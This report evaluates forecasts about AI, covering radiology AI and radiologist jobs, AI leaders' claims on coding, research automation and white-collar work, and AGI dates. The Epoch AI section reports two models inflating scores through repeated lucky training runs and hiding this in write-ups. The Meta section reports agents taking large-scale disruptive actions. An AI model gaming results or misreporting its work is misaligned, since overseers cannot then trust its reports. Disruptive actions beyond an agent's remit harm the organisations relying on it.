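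In a larger test on nearly 40,000 examinations, covering 146 conditions, RADAR had an average AUC of 0.913. Given one patient with a condition and one without, the model gives the first a higher score about 91% of the time. AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a hospital would get. If a model wrongly flagged each of 146 conditions in only 2% of the people without it, a healthy patient would receive about three false findings on average (146 × 0.02).

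RADAR also covers only part of a radiologist's work. It works on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye and isn't yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms, according to *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*, a Hangzhou newspaper report (夏, 2026).

Finding an abnormality is also easier than identifying it. In *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested the RADAR model on CT scans of 517 patients with liver tumours at a hospital that had not supplied the model's training data. The model had to choose among three kinds of malignant tumour and haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. It was right 54.4% of the time and labelled 129 of the 421 malignant tumours as benign.

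RADAR's makers had designed it to score each condition separately, not to choose between them. Yamagishi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the liver and gave it four scans per patient instead of one. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the classifier labelled only 5 malignant tumours as benign. RADAR's internal representation therefore contained much of the necessary information, but RADAR could not use it. The study did not include radiologists for comparison, so it doesn't show that doctors would have done better.

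General-purpose chatbots can attempt any kind of scan, so they test Hinton's broad claim more closely. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Google's new model scored 51%.

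A harder version followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000, or 10 points a case. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 60% right would score only 400. If it answered only the 100 cases it was most likely to get right, again with full confidence, and got 90 right, it would score 800. The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

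By mid-2026, the models were close behind the experts, and their main weakness was in estimating when their answers might be wrong. But the cases were deliberately hard, and even the experts earned fewer than half the points, so the results don't show how either group would do on an ordinary day's scans.

Results from patients in routine care are scarcer. Another DAMO model looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without dye. 夏 reports that by early August 2026 a hospital in Ningbo had run it on more than 240,000 scans and found 84 cancers, 43 of them at an early stage. DAMO puts the model's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, at 99.9%. Even at that rate, there would be about 240 false alarms in Ningbo, roughly three for every cancer found, and doctors would have to investigate them all.

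夏 also mentions a clinical trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screening group survived for a year, against 49% in the control group. Screening can raise this figure without prolonging anyone's life, because survival is counted from diagnosis. Someone who would die in June 2028 with or without screening survives six months if doctors find the cancer in December 2027, and eighteen months if they find it a year earlier. Earlier surgery may well have saved lives in Shanghai, but comparing deaths among everyone in each group would give much better evidence.

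### Radiologists working with AI

Most hospitals use AI to help a radiologist, so how well the two perform together matters more than which performs better alone. In the RADAR study, prompts from the model raised the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of real disease they found, by about 10% and cut their reading time by 30.7%. In some tests, junior radiologists with AI help found more disease than senior ones without it.

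A radiologist and software together can do better than either alone because they make different mistakes. Knowable Magazine gives an example from the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, in which software detects 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists detect 90%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.5% of the nodules (0.05 × 0.10). But to get that benefit, the radiologist has to accept the software's correct findings without dismissing a nodule they would otherwise report just because the software didn't flag it.

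In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved early software that marked suspicious spots on breast X-rays. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's breast-screening X-rays. Early trials had looked good. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 screening X-rays from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the software. Doctors at those seven did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before.

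In a separate experiment from 2004, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, probably because the absence of a prompt reassured doctors. This software was far weaker than today's, so its error rates don't apply to current products. But people still tend to trust such software too much. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate when an AI system gave them wrong answers.

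### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The number of practising radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The AI Forecast Ledger gives a larger increase of 17.3% for 2014 to 2023.

Headcount responds slowly to changes in demand because it takes five or six years to train a radiologist. Most of those who qualified by 2021 had started before Hinton spoke, so the number of new radiologists would have stayed steady for a while even if hospitals had lost interest in hiring them. Pay and vacancies are better measures of current demand. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings for radiologists, 1,470 of them more than 60 days old.

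A hospital can adopt AI heavily and still hire, as the Mayo Clinic has done. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that Mayo's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400 in 2025, which implies about 258 when Hinton made his forecast. Over the same period Mayo accumulated more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology and cardiology. One large and prestigious hospital isn't typical, but if AI were removing the need for radiologists, the effect should have appeared at Mayo before most other places.

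### Why better reading did not remove the job

A hospital that wanted software to do its radiologists' work would need many products. According to Knowable Magazine, the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI devices as of early 2026, three-quarters of them for radiology, but Mousa explains that most look for a single condition in a single type of scan. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for only a minority of American scans. Broader models such as RADAR may remove the need for so many products, but RADAR is only a few months old.

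Some of the products would work less well than they did in testing. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital, where the scanners, patients and record-keeping differ. Of the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to train models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, the cases doctors find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because both look bright on the scan.

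The hospital would still need a doctor's signature. The FDA allows most products only as aids to a physician, and it has much stricter requirements for software that works alone, which must detect and reject any scan it can't handle. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

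One exception is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It is allowed to work without a doctor, but only with good-quality images of adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage. Its maker agrees to pay damages if it gets a diagnosis wrong when used within those limits. Few companies could afford to make the same offer for every condition in every kind of scan.

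Even if the signature rule disappeared, radiologists would have other work. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. If AI cut reading time by 30.7%, as in the RADAR test, it would save about 11% of their working time (0.36 × 0.307). American caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. With 25% more cases and 11% less time on each, total work would still rise by about 11%.

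If software did all the reading, 64% of the work would remain, and scans would have to increase by 56% to keep every radiologist busy. This calculation depends heavily on the 2012 figure, which came from hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans. Software that could legally work alone would be a much greater threat to their jobs.

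Demand can grow by that much when scans become faster or cheaper. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year the productivity of radiologists reading CT scans at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 98%. No radiologists lost their jobs. From 2000 to 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, as doctors began ordering them in cases where they previously would not have. Economists call this kind of demand elastic.

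Elastic demand probably explains less about the past decade than about that earlier one. Mousa cites an estimate that only 48% of American radiologists used AI at all in 2024, and most of the products didn't read whole scans for them, so AI can't have made reading dramatically cheaper. An ageing population and wider health insurance are more likely causes of most of the growth. A shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners can also keep patients from getting scans, and faster reading won't fix that. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, says the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 technologists short.

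Until recently, AI products were too narrow and unreliable to replace radiologists, even without the rules on signatures and payment. As the products improve, those rules will matter more. Gans finds the profession's survival reassuring for other workers, since radiology looked like one of the easiest jobs to automate. But no comparable rule requires a licensed human to sign off on a computer program or a customer-service call, so radiologists are a poor guide to the newer forecasts about those jobs.

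### How Hinton revised his forecast

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected doctors and AI to interpret most images together.

Hinton gave a fuller account in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), saying he had overlooked elastic demand and hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that involved only reading scans. He still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases" and continuing their other work.

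Hinton also played down how public the forecast had been, calling it "just a lecture at a hospital". He did say it at a hospital, but he repeated it on stage at the conference Gans attended. He also underestimated the number of approved systems for interpreting scans, putting it at around a hundred. The FDA has cleared roughly 1,050 AI devices for radiology, although some only sort worklists or draft reports.

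"Wrong on timing, not direction" is a fair description of Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about reading scans, because software has moved steadily towards what he predicted. He was also wrong about the direction of jobs. He expected a surplus of radiologists, but there has been a shortage. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put his timing error at about a factor of three, while Stellar Moments, summarising a BBC interview, reports that he said a factor of two or perhaps three. A factor of two would extend his original five years to 2026, when radiologists still sign the reports, and a factor of three would extend them to 2031.

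### Whether the advice would have made the shortage worse

If American hospitals had taken Hinton's advice and admitted no trainees from 2017 onwards, the country would have started losing new radiologists only in 2022 or 2023, because people already in training would have continued to qualify. Training programmes offered 1,208 places in 2025, a record and 4% more than in 2024. Assuming about 1,100 places a year, the country would have had 4,400 to 5,500 fewer radiologists by the end of 2026, which is well over half the number of jobs advertised in May. Other countries would have had few radiologists to spare. For example, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from the medical AI company Harrison.ai, cites a 32% shortfall of senior radiologists in the UK.

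The advice had some logic. A student who started in 2016 would qualify in about 2022 and then expect to work for decades, so waiting for proof that the job was disappearing would have been a mistake. But the advice wrongly treated training too many radiologists as equal in harm to training too few. With a surplus, some radiologists will have wasted years of study, but they are still doctors and can move to other kinds of medicine. A shortage makes patients wait longer for a diagnosis, and the country needs at least five years to recover from it.

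Hinton now accepts that his timeline was too short by a factor of three, which moves his date to 2031. Even if AI takes over nearly all reading of scans that year, his advice to stop training radiologists would still have been bad. Hospitals that stopped training in 2017 would by then have gone without new radiologists for eight or nine years. The case for caution is stronger for students who start now, because they will qualify at around that time.

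## AI company leaders on coding, research and jobs, 2024 to 2026

Programming has no equivalent of the rules that require a radiologist's signature, so AI could spread as fast as programmers chose to use it. From early 2025, the heads of AI companies predicted when that would happen and when AI would change research and office work. Many of their deadlines were only months away, so several have already passed.

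| Date | Who | Claim | Deadline | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Some did, mainly in programming | No score: hedged |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About half at Anthropic, less elsewhere | Miss |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | 70% to 90% at Anthropic in January 2026 | No score: hedged |
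| May 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | | Open, hedged |
| June 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | Systems with novel insights "likely" arrive | End of 2026 | AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics | Hit |
| October 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced one on 6 September | Hit, by OpenAI's own measure |
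| October 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | | Open |
| January 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | AI "may" handle most or all software engineering | January 2027 | | Open, hedged |
| February 2026 | Suleyman, Microsoft | AI automates most white-collar tasks | August 2027 | | Open |

### The claim that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took questions about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

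He added that a programmer would still have to decide what the program should do, how to design it, how it should fit with other people's code and whether the design was secure. His claim was therefore about deployment, specifically who writes the code. He expected AI to take over the remaining work eventually but gave no date.

Amodei's "I think we'll be there" is a forecast, and its deadline was 10 September 2025. He said only that AI "may" write essentially all code, though many people missed the hedge. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quoted him correctly in the text, but the caption under his photograph omitted the hedge and said he predicted that AI would be writing all code in a year.

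People then argued about whose code he had meant. He introduced the figure with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. But he was answering a general question about employment and spoke of a "world", and most listeners took him to mean all code.

Amodei defended the narrower version that autumn in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. He said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly."

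*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in October 2025, examined the narrower version of the forecast seven months after it was made. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers add to a shared code base and that colleagues use or the company may release. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If single-use scripts also counted, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

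The 50% figure is rough because Redwood pieced it together from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. In September, Amodei himself had put the share at "70, 80, 90%", a range too wide to settle whether his forecast had come true.

Still, the prediction was wrong on either reading. Anthropic makes one of the most popular AI programming tools and its engineers use it heavily, so if Anthropic was at about half in October, the whole software industry can't have reached 90% in September. Redwood interpreted "three to six months" as implying odds of about 65% that AI would reach 90% within six months. At those odds, Amodei's Brier score is 0.42 (0.65²), worse than if he had said 50%.

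The share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, said he hadn't written any code by hand for more than two months and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. *AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. The spokesperson's range is safer to use because Cherny's team builds Claude Code and writes about 90% of it with the tool itself. If Anthropic as a whole reached 90% around then, it took between ten and eleven months, a slippage ratio of about 1.8. Redwood had guessed 9 to 15 months, or a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5.

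The evidence for the industry as a whole is weaker. Nolan cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which estimated that AI writes about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub, and less in other countries. Research takes months to publish, so that figure describes an earlier period, and AI's share has almost certainly grown since. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the forecast by someone who had expected to mock it, concluded without offering data that AI might well be writing 90% or more of new lines by then. If that is right, the ratio for the industry is about 2, but if the industry still hasn't reached 90% in December 2026, the ratio will be at least 3.5.

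Redwood criticized Amodei less for the missed prediction than for failing to admit it, and pointed out that he had an incentive to suggest AI was progressing on his schedule. Amodei has since told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the technology has advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about the next decade, but it leaves little basis for a deadline three to six months away.

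At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Nolan. That would include much of the design work he had left to humans in his prediction the previous March.

### Krishna's lower forecast

The day after Amodei spoke in March 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with him at a conference in Texas. Fore quotes Krishna as saying that the number would be "more like 20-30%". Krishna said AI programming made sense for some simple uses, but there were just as many complicated ones where it did not.

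For the next six months Krishna was much closer than Amodei. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. The 29% in the *Science* study also falls within Krishna's range. But Google's share was already above 25% when he spoke, so he was predicting almost no change. He was right about 2025 but wrong to describe his range as a limit on what AI was suited to, because Anthropic had gone far past it by January 2026. His forecast gets no formal score because he gave no date and said "could".

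He was also optimistic about programmers' jobs. He argued that a company whose programmers get more done wins customers from its rivals and can then afford to build more products. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also expected growth at the time, forecasting that software development jobs would increase by 17% between 2023 and 2033.

### Why share of code is a poor measure of productivity

Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand. AI could write 900 of those lines, leaving 100 for the programmers. Or the programmers could keep writing 1,000 lines while AI adds 9,000 more, for tools and experiments that nobody would have paid for before. AI's share is 90% in both cases, but in the second the programmers write as much code as before, and the gain depends on whether the extra 9,000 lines are worth having. In Daring Fireball's view, much of the growth has been additional code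 of this kind.

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. If coding takes up 40% of the working week, and AI does 90% of it instantly, the programmer saves 36% of the week and can get about 1.6 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.64). Time spent checking the AI's work reduces the gain. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code.

One reader of Redwood's article was surprised by this and expected a factor of at least four, because good companies don't let worthless code into a shared code base. That is a fair objection to the idea that the extra code is mostly junk. But few programming jobs would allow someone to get four times as much done, since the programmer would have to have been spending 83% of their time writing code and would now have to spend none reviewing what the AI produced.

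OpenAI's researchers are a useful test, because the company publishes data on how they use AI. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) analysed the charts that OpenAI released in November 2026. Lines of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments need computer chips as well as code, and using AI to write code doesn't increase the supply of chips.

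A survey question in the same OpenAI release measures productivity more directly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If six people with the agents can do the work of ten without them, each does about 1.7 times as much work (10 ÷ 6). The question was hypothetical, and people may answer such questions carelessly, but 1.7 is much closer to Redwood's guess than to an eightfold rise.

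### Agents in the workforce

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time. In a blog post on 6 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might start working alongside employees that year and noticeably change how much companies produce, according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year*. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, soon gave examples of tasks for agents, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

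A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared Altman's and Weil's words with what had happened since, and concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that AI had not done so. His case is strong for the work Weil described. OpenAI released an agent in July 2025 that could browse the web and act on what it found, but the release of such a product does not show that companies got noticeably more done because of it.

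Programming is the exception. Cherny's two months without writing code began in about November 2025, and he later reported submitting 22 batches of changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. In about a week and a half, his team built a new product for people who don't program. Altman had claimed only that the "first" agents might join the workforce, so a few companies would have been enough, and by December 2025 there was at least one. The claim still gets no score, because he said "may". If he had said "will", people would have disagreed at length about what it means to "materially change" a company's output.

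### Novel insights and mathematics

Altman made a firmer prediction in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 satisfy even a demanding reading of "novel insights", which is vague enough to also cover a small trick for speeding up a program.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Todd adds that in September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, though formal validation could take several years. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of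 very hard problems with known answers, had meanwhile risen from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94%.

Altman's forecast therefore came true, and if anything it was too modest. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) was also too modest, forecasting only small discoveries for 2026.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did better with his July 2025 forecast of progress in mathematics. Todd names him as one of the few people who saw that progress coming. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy", but it came true within about 15 months. Todd picked Schmidt out because he turned out to be right, however, so this one success doesn't show that his other forecasts deserve the same trust.

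Mathematics also lacks most of the obstacles that delayed the promises about cancer care and cars, because an AI's results there need hardly any deployment. A proof is useful as soon as it is correct, and other mathematicians or a computer can check it. Nobody has to buy it, insure it or fit it into a hospital's records system. An AI can also fail at a problem many times without hurting anyone, and only the successful attempt matters, whereas a robotaxi's worst mistake matters more than all its good trips.

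### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI two goals for automating its own research. AI Productivity describes them as an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the promise, wrote this definition, took the measurements and announced the result, so it could have judged its own work generously. But the definition is reasonable, because human interns also need help and work on tasks that somebody else has defined.

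OpenAI was fairly open about how much human help its agents received. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The staff had nevertheless come to depend on the agents. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for each working day of human labour. Attendance fell at the office hours that teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

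Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay at the same time, in which he warned of the dangers of this acceleration and hoped the industry would slow down, so the company was not treating the milestone purely as good news.

OpenAI published more precise figures in a follow-up on 18 November. EconoTimes reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of task. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

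OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents between March and October. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to hand over tasks that agents are good at, and understates it if they grew more ambitious. Either way, OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, and an agent that finishes a third of day-long tasks by itself will presumably need a lot of supervision on those longer ones.

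Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a much harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each. The models had to beat a strong existing method for the later stages of AI training by inventing a new one. Epoch then compared their inventions with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

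On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after equal amounts of time and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing it "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they still failed to match it.

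This doesn't overturn OpenAI's claim, because Epoch tested whether models could come up with a new training method alone and match a published paper. That would be expected of the fully autonomous researcher OpenAI has promised for March 2028, not of an intern, and in October 2026 the tested models were far from achieving it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most tests overstate agents' abilities because they use narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

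The misleading write-ups are more of a problem for the intern claim, because a supervisor has to check everything done by an intern who hides failed experiments. The research intern still counts as a hit on OpenAI's definition, and it arrived on time, with a slippage ratio of about 1. The agents may also improve quickly. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". That difficulty will make the March 2028 claim harder to score too, unless OpenAI says beforehand what would count as failure.

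### White-collar jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030. The interviewer Alex Kantrowitz raised the claim with him that July, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2025).

Amodei had explained his reasoning at the think tank in March. As long as AI is bad at some small parts of a job, he said, a human doing those parts becomes more productive. But he thought that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off", in every industry. This is a plausible account of how a job could look safe for years and then disappear, but it leaves open how long humans will still be needed for the last parts. The example of radiologists shows that this can be a decade.

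Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter deadline. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers do at a computer. The forecast runs until August 2027. It is about tasks, so it could come true without half of those people losing their jobs, but it would still require a very large change. Todd reports that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Even if all of those were white-collar tasks, and white-collar tasks made up only half of the total, AI was helping with about 11% of white-collar tasks. For Suleyman's forecast to come true, AI would have to be doing most of them without help 20 months later.

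In October 2026 Epoch AI set six AI models 11 tasks from its own office work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Asking whether the models could automate Epoch, Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on a test that included the two newest leading models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is a small organisation with demanding work, so a model could fail there and still be good enough for many offices. But its tasks are the kind that people do at a computer, and Suleyman's deadline was then nine months away.

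Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to replace staff with AI agents but gave up. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that 2025 would be the year when an AI agent could code and solve problems like "a good mid-level engineer", though he thought dramatic change might not come until 2026. In August 2026 the technology site Ars Technica described an internal report on what happened next. According to a summary of the article in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Meta had planned to become "AI-native" and to cut some teams by 60%, but abandoned the effort after agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". Zuckerberg may have been right about how well an agent could code, but an agent that occasionally causes widespread disruption is still hard to use in place of an engineer.

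The clearest sign of an effect on American jobs comes from a Stanford study logged in the AI Forecast Ledger in the same month. It found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 19% relative to occupations that AI affects less. The absolute change depends on what happened in the less affected occupations. If employment of young workers there had grown by 10%, for example, their employment in the exposed occupations would have fallen by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89).

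Comparing the two groups removes the effect of a recession that hits everyone, but not the effect of problems specific to exposed industries, such as technology companies cutting back after overhiring. Nolan makes the same reservation about entry-level software jobs, where openings have declined while AI has written more of the code.

The American job market as a whole has changed much less. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that as of October 2026 it had not had a large effect on employment. Both findings can be true because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. If they made up 3% of it, a 19% fall in their jobs would lower total employment by less than 0.6%, which would be easy to miss among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

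The Stanford figure also offers a rough check on Amodei's warning. Even if AI caused the entire 19% fall, some of which may have happened before he spoke, that is less than two-fifths of the 50% loss he warned about. But more than three years of his five remain, and if he is right, the first losses should appear in entry-level jobs in exposed fields.

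## Dates given for artificial general intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Technology executives have also given dates for AGI, and most of these dates are still in the future. Only one of the forecasts below was firm enough to score and has passed its deadline, and it was wrong.

| Who | Said in | Claim | What the speaker meant by it | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2023 | "Full" AGI | | 2029 | Open |
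| Musk | April 2024 | AGI "probably next year, within two years" | Smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Miss |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI exceeds all humans together in five years | Total computing by AI | April 2029 | Open |
| Musk | July 2026 | The same, in about five years | Knowledge, behaviour and culture | Mid-2031 | Open |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI is superhuman at "anything digital" | Excludes physical work | End of 2027 | Open |
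| Musk | September 2026 | AI outperforms people in all fields | | End of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could" come "as early as 2026" | A list of abilities, scored below | None | No score: hedged |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Much the same list | April 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI is "likely" if AI keeps improving for "a year or two longer" | The same list | June 2028 | Open, conditional |
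| Altman | January 2025 | AGI "probably" arrives in this presidential term | Does what very skilled people in important jobs do | January 2029 | Open |
| Altman | August 2026 | AGI | | End of 2026 | Open |
| Huang, Nvidia | March 2024 | AGI in five years | Does well on every test people can set | March 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | Has all human cognitive abilities | End of 2030 | Open |
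| Son, SoftBank | October 2023 | AGI within ten years | Ten times as intelligent as all people together | October 2033 | Open |
| Son, SoftBank | June 2024 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times as smart as a person | 2035 | Open |

The table treats "early 2027" as ending in April.

### The date that has passed

In April 2024 Musk told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes a looser prediction from the same interview, "within two years", or by April 2026.

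AI has since solved mathematical problems that no person had managed to solve. That doesn't make it smarter than everyone, though a defender could say that Musk was only a little early. Musk himself seems to think that AI still has some way to go, since he posted on 31 August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the two forecasts and concluded that Musk had quietly moved his date back by two years. Both times, Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply.

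The slippage ratio for the 2024 forecast is already at least 1.3. If the new date is right and the two forecasts refer to the same thing, the ratio will be about 1.9, which would be much better than for most of Musk's driving forecasts.

Three weeks later, Musk moved his date back, saying he expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). His oldest forecast, made in 2023, gave the latest date, with "full" AGI by 2029 (The Irish Times, 2024). He then brought the date forward by more than three years before starting to move it back. His driverless car forecasts followed much the same pattern, with the 2014 forecast allowing the most time and coming closest.

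### What Altman and Huang now say

Altman's dates have moved earlier. In January 2025 he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2026 he gave the end of 2026 as the date, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology report that links the date to OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027.

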